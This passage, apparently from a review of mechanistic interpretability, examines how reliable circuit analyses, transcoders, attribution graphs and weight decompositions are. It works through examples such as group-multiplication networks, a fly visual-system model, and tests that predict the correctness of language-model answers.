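A circuit may also pass the usual tests because almost every task needs it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani studied six tasks in five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used a fast approximation to estimate every component's effect and selected the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half the examples.

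When the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, the circuits were consistent across examples, with a median of 88.6% of an example's selected components belonging to the task's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. A second way of estimating effects gave a gap of 5.4 points. When the components were individual MLP neurons, ablating a task's own circuit did far more damage than ablating another task's, but a median of only 3.9% of an example's selected neurons belonged to the task's circuit.

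The two methods of estimating effects also selected different circuits for the same task. Measured by heads and layers, these circuits had an overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Supporting a claim that a circuit "does addition" requires comparing it with the circuits for other tasks and, ideally, with the circuit that a second method selects.

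### A fly's visual system with known wiring

The flyvis network is a good test of whether knowing what each part of a network stands for removes the problem, because its designers built it from the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system. It represents 64 identified cell types and has 604 adjustable strengths for the connections between them. The designers trained 50 versions to estimate motion in films. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) intervened directly on the cell types and connections.

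He first silenced T4 and T5, two groups of cells that detect motion. Afterward, 40 of the 50 versions of the network handled at most two of eight test clips correctly, but two versions still handled at least six. Some of the damage may have been direct, because T4 and T5 supply eight of the 34 inputs to the part of the network that reads out the motion.

Dhawan also looked for small sets of cell types that would keep T4 and T5 tuned to roughly their usual directions. Starting from 21 core types, he added up to 15 more, one at a time. The search succeeded in 25 versions, after a median of seven additions. The added types included Mi1 in all 25 and TmY15 in 23, but otherwise varied. The standard motion pathways from fly anatomy met the same criterion in only four of the 50 versions. The criterion was also lenient, since only two of the six successful sets that Dhawan rechecked still passed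 when he additionally required responses of roughly normal size.

The estimated importance of a connection depended on the intervention. The measured effects of replacing a connection's signal with an average had a correlation of 0.872 with estimates designed for that replacement, but only 0.126 with estimates designed for setting the connection to zero.

The known wiring made it possible to state and test each hypothesis about a named cell type, but training still produced versions that worked differently. Only 190 of the 400 preferred directions of T4 and T5 cells were within 45° of those in real flies. A finding about one version therefore doesn't automatically apply to the others, let alone to the fly.

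### How researchers separated two accounts of group multiplication

Researchers have had more success with networks that combine shuffles. Given two shuffles of five cards, the network must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 shuffles, so there are 14,400 pairs. Each neuron in the single hidden layer adds a number that depends on the first shuffle to a number that depends on the second, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

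Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with representations, which translate each shuffle into a matrix so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles. On their account, the network scores each possible answer *c* for the pair *a*, *b* by

score(*c*) = tr(*ρ*(*a*) *ρ*(*b*) *ρ*(*c*⁻¹))

Here *ρ*(*a*) is the matrix for *a*, *c*⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *c*, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the correct answer, *c*⁻¹ undoes the combined shuffle, so the score reaches its maximum.

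Their evidence was substantial. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in their main network's output scores. Removing the part of the hidden layer that held one representation's combined matrix raised the network's loss, a measure of its error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network but could not find the matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They found instead that most neurons respond to cosets, which are sets of shuffles that share a property, such as where they move a certain card.

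For example, suppose the first shuffle moves card 1 to position *j*, and the second moves whatever is in position *k* to position 5. Card 1 ends up in position 5 only if *j* = *k*. The network can test this with a neuron that adds *v*(*j*) and −*v*(*k*), where *v* takes the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the five positions. The sum is 0 only when *j* = *k*, but the neuron also outputs 0 for negative sums, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of card and final position, are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

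Stander and colleagues supported this account with interventions. If it is correct, reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution should destroy the cancellation, while reversing both should preserve it, and the results matched these predictions. They also replaced each neuron's rule with the absolute value of its sum. This reduced the loss, which they said the representation account did not predict.

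Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that these interventions could not settle the matter. They repeated them on networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 53. Since 53 is prime, the only cosets are single numbers or the whole set, so the coset account cannot apply. The results followed the same pattern anyway:

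| Intervention | Accuracy on shuffles | Accuracy on remainders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the contributions of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |

The absolute value also reduced the loss on remainders, from 0.0711 to 0.0045. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues explain that a neuron's ordinary output for a sum *s* is (*s* + |*s*|)/2, and the *s*/2 terms cancel across the hidden layer, leaving the |*s*|/2 terms. Using |*s*| instead roughly doubles what remains, which makes a network that already answers correctly more confident.

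A proof of performance did separate the explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the correct answer's lead in that network. It then calculates a limit on how much smaller the lead could be in the real network. If the ideal lead is 5 and the limit is 3, the real lead is at least 2, so the real network must be right. With a limit of 7, the program can't guarantee that the network is right. A good explanation lets the program guarantee a high accuracy faster than running the network on every pair would.

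On 100 networks trained on shuffles, the coset explanation never gave a guarantee above 0%. The representation explanation didn't explain the multiplication step, so it gave no useful guarantee either. A new explanation that combined the two gave an average guarantee of 50.4%, and at least 95% for 45 of the networks. Computing its guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair.

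According to the new explanation, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, and each neuron responds to a pair of them. This accounts for both earlier findings, that the neurons' values come from matrix entries and that they are constant on cosets. They are constant because shuffles that move a vector to the same place give the same value. The explanation also accounts for why networks learn one four-dimensional representation more often than another. The first needs at least five vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while the second needs at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons.

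The earlier explanations were therefore incomplete, though many of their observations were correct. The guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence against the coset account, because the program may have allowed for larger errors than actually occur. Guarantees near 100% are strong evidence for the new explanation, but about half the networks got 0%, and many of these turned out not to fit the explanation. The method will be harder to apply to larger networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which developed the approach, found that worst-case errors can build up across components until the guarantee is useless, even when the actual errors are small.

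### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss two replies to their results. The first is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the network. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. The second reply is that the criteria are too weak. Choosing the simplest explanation would not solve this, because having one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's internal states, justify leaving out any component, and pass several kinds of test.

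The practical reply is enough only when the surviving explanations lead to the same decision about the planned use, such as which edit to make. The work on shuffles supports stricter criteria, because requiring a guarantee revealed gaps that the earlier ablations and interventions had missed. It also shows that such criteria can be hard to meet, since the best explanation covered only about half of some very small networks.

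### Reporting what the survivors share

When several explanations pass the same tests, a researcher can report what they all imply. In the small network, the models that fit the undisturbed runs predict that the output will change by −3*a* when she sets *h*₁ to 0 at *x* = 3. If she also has good reason to think that neither coefficient is negative, *a* lies between 0 and 2, so the change is between −6 and 0. None of the remaining models predicts a rise, but they differ in how large a fall they predict, so she should report the range. Similarly, for the XOR circuit with 24 interpretations, "both first-layer neurons distinguish the number of 1s" is a safer claim than "the first neuron computes NAND".

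Agreement among explanations that pass the same tests is more convincing when researchers have searched hard for alternatives. Several runs of one method may agree because they share the same bias. As Chen and colleagues continued their search, fewer connections were common to all the circuits they had found. A report should therefore state the networks, inputs and interventions used, the search methods, the threshold for passing, and how many explanations passed.

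The fly-network results support the claim that in the 25 of 50 trained versions where this search met the tuning criterion, every successful set it found included Mi1. They do not establish that Mi1 is necessary, because the search added one cell type at a time and could have missed sets without it. To test necessity, a researcher would exclude Mi1 from the start and search again.

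## Checking replacement models trained to imitate a layer

Every part of the fly network had a name before training, but the trained versions still worked differently. Replacement models have a similar weakness. To build one, researchers train a more readable component to imitate part of a network, put it in that part's place, and study it. The replacement has a known location in the network, so it is more than a fit to inputs and outputs. But its own parts come from fitting and may not correspond to anything in the part it replaced.

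### How a transcoder imitates a layer

The part that researchers usually replace is an MLP layer, which is hard to read because one concept may involve thousands of its neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced such layers with transcoders. A transcoder has many more features than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active on any input. Each feature *i* has an encoder vector **e**ᵢ, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector **d**ᵢ, which it adds to the output:

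*z*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ·**x** + *b*ᵢ)  
output = *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + **c**

Here **x** is the layer's input, *z*ᵢ is the feature's activation, *b*ᵢ and **c** are constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Training adjusts all the vectors and constants to minimise

|MLP(**x**) − output|² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term penalises bad imitation. The second penalises activity, so a larger *λ* leaves fewer features active.

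A sparse autoencoder has almost the same form as a transcoder, but it reconstructs the activations it receives instead of predicting the layer's output. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that researchers underestimated how much this difference matters. A sparse autoencoder only has to describe what the activations contain, while a transcoder is meant to describe how the layer computes. A transcoder can have readable features and tiny errors but still compute the output differently from the layer. It is mechanistically faithful if it computes the output in the same way.

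Accepting this risk makes the arithmetic much simpler. Suppose feature A in an early layer has an activation of 2, and the dot product of its decoder vector with the encoder vector of a later feature B is 0.5. Then A directly adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to B's input. The 0.5 is the same for every text, so researchers can learn something about B without running the network. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small. They calculated which pieces of words would activate it most and got "kowski", "owsky", "chenko" and "zyk", so it apparently responds to Polish and similar surnames.

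### From transcoders to an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the layer where they sit and to every later one. If **a**ₖ lists the feature activations at layer *k*, and *D*ₖₗ holds those features' decoder vectors for layer *l*, the imitation of layer *l*'s output is

**ŷ**ₗ = *D*₁ₗ**a**₁ + *D*₂ₗ**a**₂ + … + *D*ₗₗ**a**ₗ

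Training fits all the layers together. Ameisen and colleagues built these transcoders for a small 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. They then drew attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt lead to one output. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and record its activations, including where each attention head looks.
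2. Substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers, and add an error term at each layer and text position to make up the difference between the real output and the imitation. Keep the attention patterns fixed.
3. Draw a node for each input token (a word or piece of a word), active feature, error term and candidate output. The weight of an arrow is the source's activation times a fixed connection strength, as in the example with A and B.
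4. Delete the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output. The default setting removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

With the error terms included, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is no evidence that the two work the same way, because the error terms are set to produce it. The error terms are also specific to one prompt, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the match holds only for that input.

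Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also leaves out how they were computed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the network continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why an attention head attended to it, so it misses the interesting part of the computation, which is matching the second "Aunt" to the first.

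### A memory that the network lacks

Olah built a case in which the right answer is known. The network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. For each number it computes

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

so it needs two neurons per number. Most entries in the training inputs are 0, and the rest lie between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data finds almost exactly these neurons.

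Olah then made one input, **p** = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for about 5% of the transcoder's training data. The network stayed the same, and it treats **p** like any other list. But the transcoder gained a feature of the form

**p** · ReLU(*λ*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) − *b*)

which recognises **p** and outputs the answer in one go. (This *λ* is a scale inside the feature, not the sparsity penalty.) The features for the first three numbers also changed, so that they no longer responded to **p**.

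The sparsity penalty explains this, because the correct solution needs three active features on **p** and the memorising feature replaces them with one. If **p** is 5% of the data, this lowers the average number of active features per input by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. Any errors the memorising feature causes on inputs similar to **p** add little to the average loss, because few training inputs have several of those three numbers active together. Using fewer features on **p** matters only if there is a sparsity penalty and **p** is repeated in the data. Olah varied the strength of the penalty and the amount of repetition, and found that their product determined whether memorising features formed.

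A simplified version shows how the two computations differ. Suppose the inputs are nonnegative, *λ* = 1 and *b* = 2, and the altered feature for *x*₁ is ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂ − *x*₃), with the altered features for *x*₂ and *x*₃ defined in the same way.

| First three inputs | Network | Transcoder with the memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
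| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The transcoder imitates the network perfectly in the first two rows, which resemble common training data. In the third row, lowering one input slightly lowers all three of the transcoder's outputs, although the network treats the numbers independently. In the last row, the transcoder gets both numbers wrong.

Language models memorise some texts, so a transcoder feature that responds to one famous passage may be faithful to the network. The transcoder's training data can't show whether it is, because a memorising feature helps the transcoder fit repeated text whether or not the network has such a feature. Testing with slightly altered copies of the passage is more informative.

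### Comparing slopes as well as outputs

The third row suggests a remedy, which is to compare how the network and the transcoder respond to small changes. A layer's Jacobian is the table of these responses. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the change in output *i* per unit of change in input *j*. For the first three numbers at **p**, the tables are

network: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)  
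transcoder: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

The outputs agree at **p**, but six of the nine slopes are wrong. Jacobian matching adds the sum of the squared differences between slopes, here 6, to the quantity that training minimises. For a large layer the full table would take too much computation, so Olah compares how the two outputs change along random directions, relying on the average of many comparisons to give the same penalty.

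In the absolute-value case this removed the memorising feature, though the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted. Olah doesn't present it as a finished solution. A transcoder can artificially improve its Jacobian match by adding barely active features with steep slopes, with little loss of sparsity. A perfect match may not be desirable either. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, its Jacobian contains one large response for the active concept and nine small ones that Olah regards as by-products of the sharing.

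The same comparison can test a finished transcoder, and the results so far are poor. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that larger transcoders for the 18-layer model imitated outputs better, but their Jacobians seemed to match the layer's less closely. This is partly because a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, while the real layer can respond to changes in many more.

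Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured the match in Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google. In the layer they studied most closely, it was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The features whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron also scored about 0.3 on their own, while all the others together scored only about 0.05. A second transcoder trained from a different random start shared only about 22,000 features with the first, out of a million in each, and nearly half of the shared features were copies of neurons.

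The part of a transcoder that reliably reflects the network consists mostly of the network's own neurons. The remaining features may still be informative. Transcoders had features for specific two-word phrases far more often than the layer had neurons for them, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the network represents those phrases as units. They also tested only small changes. A score of 0.3 is hard to judge if Olah is right that some of the mismatch is harmless.

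Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) give more encouraging evidence in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time, which made most neurons easy to interpret. They then checked whether a transcoder could recover the vectors that those neurons add to the output. The average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) between a neuron's vector and the closest feature was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder. Modelling the layer's computation therefore recovered the neurons' vectors better than modelling only its output. The test was favourable because the transcoder had exactly as many features as the layer had neurons, and the same number active, whereas researchers don't know the right numbers for an ordinary network.

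### Several steps rewritten as one

Cross-layer transcoders can also fail in another way, because an early feature can directly supply a later layer's output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, published in 2026, demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*) in two steps, where each input is 1 or −1.

First layer:  
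*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)  
*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

Second layer:  
*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

If *a* and *b* differ, either *e* or *f* is 1, and if *c* and *d* differ, either *g* or *h* is 1. The sum reaches 2 only if both pairs differ, and then *i* is 1.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder imitated both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs using eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them activated on the four input combinations for which the answer is true and wrote the correct values for both layers, so the transcoder was in effect a lookup table. A graph drawn from it would have arrows to *i* from the inputs, but none from *e*, *f*, *g* or *h*.

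An intervention shows that the transcoder's version is wrong. Let *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 1 and *d* = −1, so that *e* = 1, *g* = 1 and *i* = 1. If a researcher sets *e* to 0 before the second layer runs, the sum falls to 1 and *i* becomes 0. In the transcoder's version, *i* stays at 1 because it doesn't depend on *e*. Comparing slopes would also expose the error, since the real second layer responds to *e* and the imitation doesn't. Per-layer transcoders, which imitate each layer separately, kept the two steps in this experiment.

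The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use favours the shortcut because it treats all of a feature's decoder vectors as one long vector and penalises that vector's length. If a feature has one decoder vector of length 1, adding a second of the same length for the next layer raises the total only to √2, or about 1.41. Two separate features would have a combined length of 2. Over ten layers, the total is about 3.2 for one feature and 10 for ten separate features. A feature that is already active can therefore take over the work of later layers with little added penalty.

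Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the same danger in their own graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the network completes with "Denmark", per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at layer 1. That makes the graph much easier to read, and it may be accurate if later layers only strengthen the same signal. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show.

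The evidence that shortcuts are common in real language models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, graphs built with cross-layer transcoders traced nearly all of the output to features in the first two layers, while graphs built with per-layer transcoders traced some of it to every layer.

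The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation, with early features for particular words leading almost directly to the answer. The per-layer graph combined features for words about selling with features for lists of present-tense verbs. These verb features had no counterpart in the cross-layer graph. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the answer from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the network can't have memorised.

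This is good evidence that the verb features affect the output, and weaker evidence that the per-layer account is right as a whole. Nobody knows the true circuit, and the network may reproduce the licence mostly from memory. One critic thought the case might show only that this transcoder had missed a feature. Another wanted to see an input on which the Boolean network and its imitation give different outputs, since an unfaithful circuit matters mainly when it leads to wrong predictions. That request is reasonable because the transcoder had seen all 16 possible inputs, but the intervention on *e* is already a wrong prediction, of the kind that matters to someone who plans to edit the network. It is fairer to doubt whether the result scales up, because a lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs but may be impossible for most of what a language model does.

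Penalizing each decoder vector separately would remove the reduction in the penalty. But in one informal trial on Qwen 3 models, a similar change had little effect on how activity was spread across the layers.

### How far a replacement can stray

Olah gives a reason to expect limited damage. Many sorting methods put a list in the same final order, but two that also have the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same method. Transcoders face a similar constraint because they have to match each layer's output, not only the network's final answer. A per-layer transcoder also has just one round of ReLU operations in which to do this.

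Having to match every intermediate value constrains a replacement model, but still leaves open which earlier values produced each one. The memorising feature appeared in a network with only one layer to match, but the Boolean transcoder matched both layers exactly and still missed a step. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter network agreed with the original on 98.7% of next tokens, on a narrow set of prompts. The paper concludes that a poor replacement can't explain why one kind of circuit was missing from that network's graphs. High agreement makes a poor imitation less likely, but it doesn't rule out a missing step like the Boolean transcoder's.

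Interventions on the original network are better evidence. Ameisen and colleagues drew a graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path computed the last digit from features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9", and others estimated the size of the sum. When the researchers set the "ends in 6" features to the negative of their normal activation, the paths for the last digit weakened, the ones for size stayed mostly intact, and the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the network had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By that logic, doing the same to the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the answer was 91. The experiment supports the division into separate paths but not the exact arithmetic.

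They also tested their graphs and transcoders more broadly:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Same most likely next token after replacing all MLP layers, without error terms (18-layer model) | 50% of prompts |
| Error in imitating the MLP outputs | about 11.5% (18-layer model), 21.7% (Haiku) |
| Influence on the output that traces back to input tokens, one example prompt | 61% cross-layer, 37% per-layer |
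| Inputs to nodes that come from features or tokens, weighted by influence, same prompt | 80% cross-layer, 78% per-layer |
| Rank correlation between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it | 0.72 |
| Similarity in direction between the effects of a change in the replacement and in the network, one layer later | about 0.8 |

The 50% figure is less bad than it looks, because the test prompts were ones on which the network was right but not very confident. Even so, a replacement that picks a different word half the time can't stand in for the network unless error terms are added. In the example prompt, 39% of the influence on the output began at error terms, which have no incoming arrows and no interpretation. The share can be far higher on unusual input. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every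 node on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace what led the network to refuse.

The similarity of 0.8 applied only to the layer right after the change. The differences grew with each further layer, and the effects diverged more in size than in direction. An attribution graph therefore shows a feature's effects on nearby layers more reliably than its effects on the network's last layers.

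Some of the successful interventions were also easier tests than they look. Suppose a graph has A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the probability of a word. With attention fixed, reducing A must reduce B almost by arithmetic, because the researcher removes exactly the signal that B receives. Only the effects on C and on the word test the network, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. In the case studies, they usually tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect, and they often had to push features well below zero to change the output. The correlation of 0.72 came from a fixed range of layers, so it avoids the problem of choosing the range with the largest effect.

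A useful control is to make the same change to randomly chosen features outside the groups under study, matching the number in each layer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses this control to test whether changing the chosen features has a larger effect than an equally large disturbance would. For a graph from a cross-layer transcoder, researchers should also interrupt the signal between the layers that the graph skips. If later layers only strengthen an early signal, the behaviour should largely remain. If it breaks down, as it does when *e* is set to 0, the graph has left out a step.

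### Taking apart the weights instead

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, attribute these difficulties to a transcoder having a different mathematical form from the layer it imitates, which makes it hard to relate its features to the weights that perform the computation. They split the network's own weights into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. They train these pieces with the aim that only a few are needed on any input and the rest can be removed in any combination, including combinations that a search has picked to do the most harm.

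This last condition discourages pieces that memorise particular inputs. If training split one general operation into many narrow pieces, each for a particular input, and marked only one as needed at a time, the split would fail the test. Switching some of the others back on would make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction. In a language model with 67 million parameters, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many available, whereas the number of working transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

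The pieces still come from an imperfect fit. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful ways to remove supposedly unneeded pieces. After 20 search steps, the difference between the altered and original predictions was 0.83, on a scale where 0 means identical. After 320 steps it was 40.2, enough to destroy the behaviour. They argue that such combinations are extremely rare and that a useful description can ignore some of them. A claim that a piece plays no part on a given input is then true for most ways of removing it together with others, but not all.

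## Comparing predictions on unfamiliar inputs and interventions

If knowing the right components adds evidence, it should help most where nobody has collected data. A fitted model can only extend the patterns in its data, whereas a grounded model should keep working on new inputs as long as the network uses the same mechanism. Few researchers have given both kinds of model the same test. The most direct comparison so far is on the practical problem of predicting whether a language model's answer is correct.

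### Predicting which answers are right

Huang and colleagues used the price-range task and four others: completing a sentence with the right name, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following an instruction. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each task they used a familiar set of prompts and two shifted sets, which changed something that shouldn't matter, such as the language or spelling. They picked changes that lowered the network's accuracy. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign cut its accuracy on the price-range task from 96% to 91%, and rewording the sentences in the name task cut it from 98% to 71%.

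The predictor that takes the least computation is the network's confidence, the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. Another predictor is a probe trained on examples to distinguish activations that lead to right answers from those that lead to wrong ones. Researchers often place this probe at the last token of the prompt, a choice that requires no knowledge of how the network solves the task.

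Counterfactual simulation requires a proposed algorithm. In the name task, the algorithm has a variable for whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence. If the test sentence mentions Mary and then John, and the network answers "Mary", the variable should have the value "first". The researcher copies the activations that stand for this variable into runs on, say, ten other sentences that the network completes correctly. If the algorithm is right, each run should now give the first name in its own sentence. If nine of the ten do, the answer "Mary" gets a score of 0.9. A low score suggests that the network reached "Mary" without computing the variable properly, so the answer is less trustworthy.

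Huang and colleagues compared the methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the AUC on familiar prompts, then on one shifted set per task. The confidence column uses the best of four variants each time.

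| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at last token | Probe at the algorithm's variables | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.955 → 0.693 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Names, new language | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.914 → 0.806 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Facts, new language | 0.836 → 0.908 | 0.895 → 0.808 | 0.895 → 0.910 | 0.924 → 0.939 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
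| Instruction, reworded prompt | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.940 → 0.650 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

On familiar prices, the last-token probe scored 0.955 and simulation scored 0.907. With the new currency, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while simulation scored 0.856. Simulation had the highest AUC in eight of the ten shifted settings.

Confidence matched or beat simulation in some tests. It scored higher on familiar multiple-choice questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law and share little except the format. Huang and colleagues think simulation had no advantage there because they knew only a small part of the mechanism. When they lengthened the prompts in the instruction task, confidence in the answer's own words scored 0.931, against 0.860 for one version of simulation. But on familiar prices the same measure scored 0.498, no better than guessing. The network answers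 that task in free text, and nobody has a principled way to add up the probabilities of all the wordings that mean "yes".

### How much of the lead comes from grounding

The probe and the simulation differ in more than their grounding. Only the probe needs examples of wrong answers to learn from. Simulation needs an algorithm, pairs of inputs for locating its variables, and many extra runs of the network for every prediction. Those runs test whether a variable has the same effect against many backgrounds, which might help even if the algorithm were only roughly right.

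Simulation's results also depend on the scoring rule. A researcher can use the probability of the first few words after the swap, or write rules that extract the answer from the text. The 0.856 on the new currency comes from the extraction rules. Scoring by the first few words gave 0.624, slightly below the last-token probe. So grounding alone did not keep the prediction accurate on this shift, and the researcher also had to know how to read the answer.

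The table allows a fairer comparison between two probes of the same kind, one at the last token and one where interventions had located the algorithm's variables. On familiar prompts, their AUCs matched to three decimals in four of the five tasks, so familiar data gave no reason to prefer either. Over all ten shifted settings, the average AUC was 0.78 at the algorithm's variables and 0.71 at the last token. The advantage came from the tasks on prices, names and facts, while the two probes hardly differed in the multiple-choice and instruction tasks.

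Huang and colleagues checked many locations and found that most of those that predicted correctness on familiar prompts failed to do so on shifted ones. The few that still did were mostly places where an intervention also changed the answer. This is the study's best evidence that a causal role makes a component more useful on unfamiliar input, but the effect is moderate and has an exception. On reworded sentences in the name task, a probe on activations outside the algorithm's variables scored 0.749, while the probe on the variables scored 0.665.

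Places in the network with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally gave better predictions of whether the network would answer correctly, but this relation disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some early layers had a high IIA and still predicted correctness poorly, probably because the network computes the variables there whether or not it answers correctly. A component can therefore be a cause of the answer and still be a poor predictor of whether the answer is correct.

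All these shifts kept the task the same, so the right algorithm did not change. The results don't show how well simulation would do if the new prompts led the network to use a different method that also works. Simulation would then score low even when the answers were right.

### Choosing between features that look alike

A harder test is to predict the effect of an intervention before running it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a preliminary attempt to do this with features from a cross-layer transcoder. Researchers usually describe such a feature by the texts that activate it most and the output words it directly promotes. Two features can match on both descriptions and still have different effects.

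In one example, a network answers "Green" to the prompt "What is the color of grass?" Two features in similar layers are active on this prompt, and both seem to be about green. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second has no effect. The difference shows up in their connections to later features. The first connects to features for colour names in several languages, including one that makes the network say "green", while the second connects mostly to features for the six-digit codes that web pages use for colours.

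These connections led to a new prediction that the seemingly idle feature should matter for questions about codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The descriptions alone would not have suggested this experiment.

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature changed the output of a given prompt when they suppressed it. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely, and varied the information it received. If the right feature is in place *r* among *n* candidates, its normalised rank is

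(*r* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

which is 0 for first place, 1 for last place and 0.5 on average for guessing.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and output words | 0.446 |
| Texts and later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| Texts, output words and later features | 0.355 |

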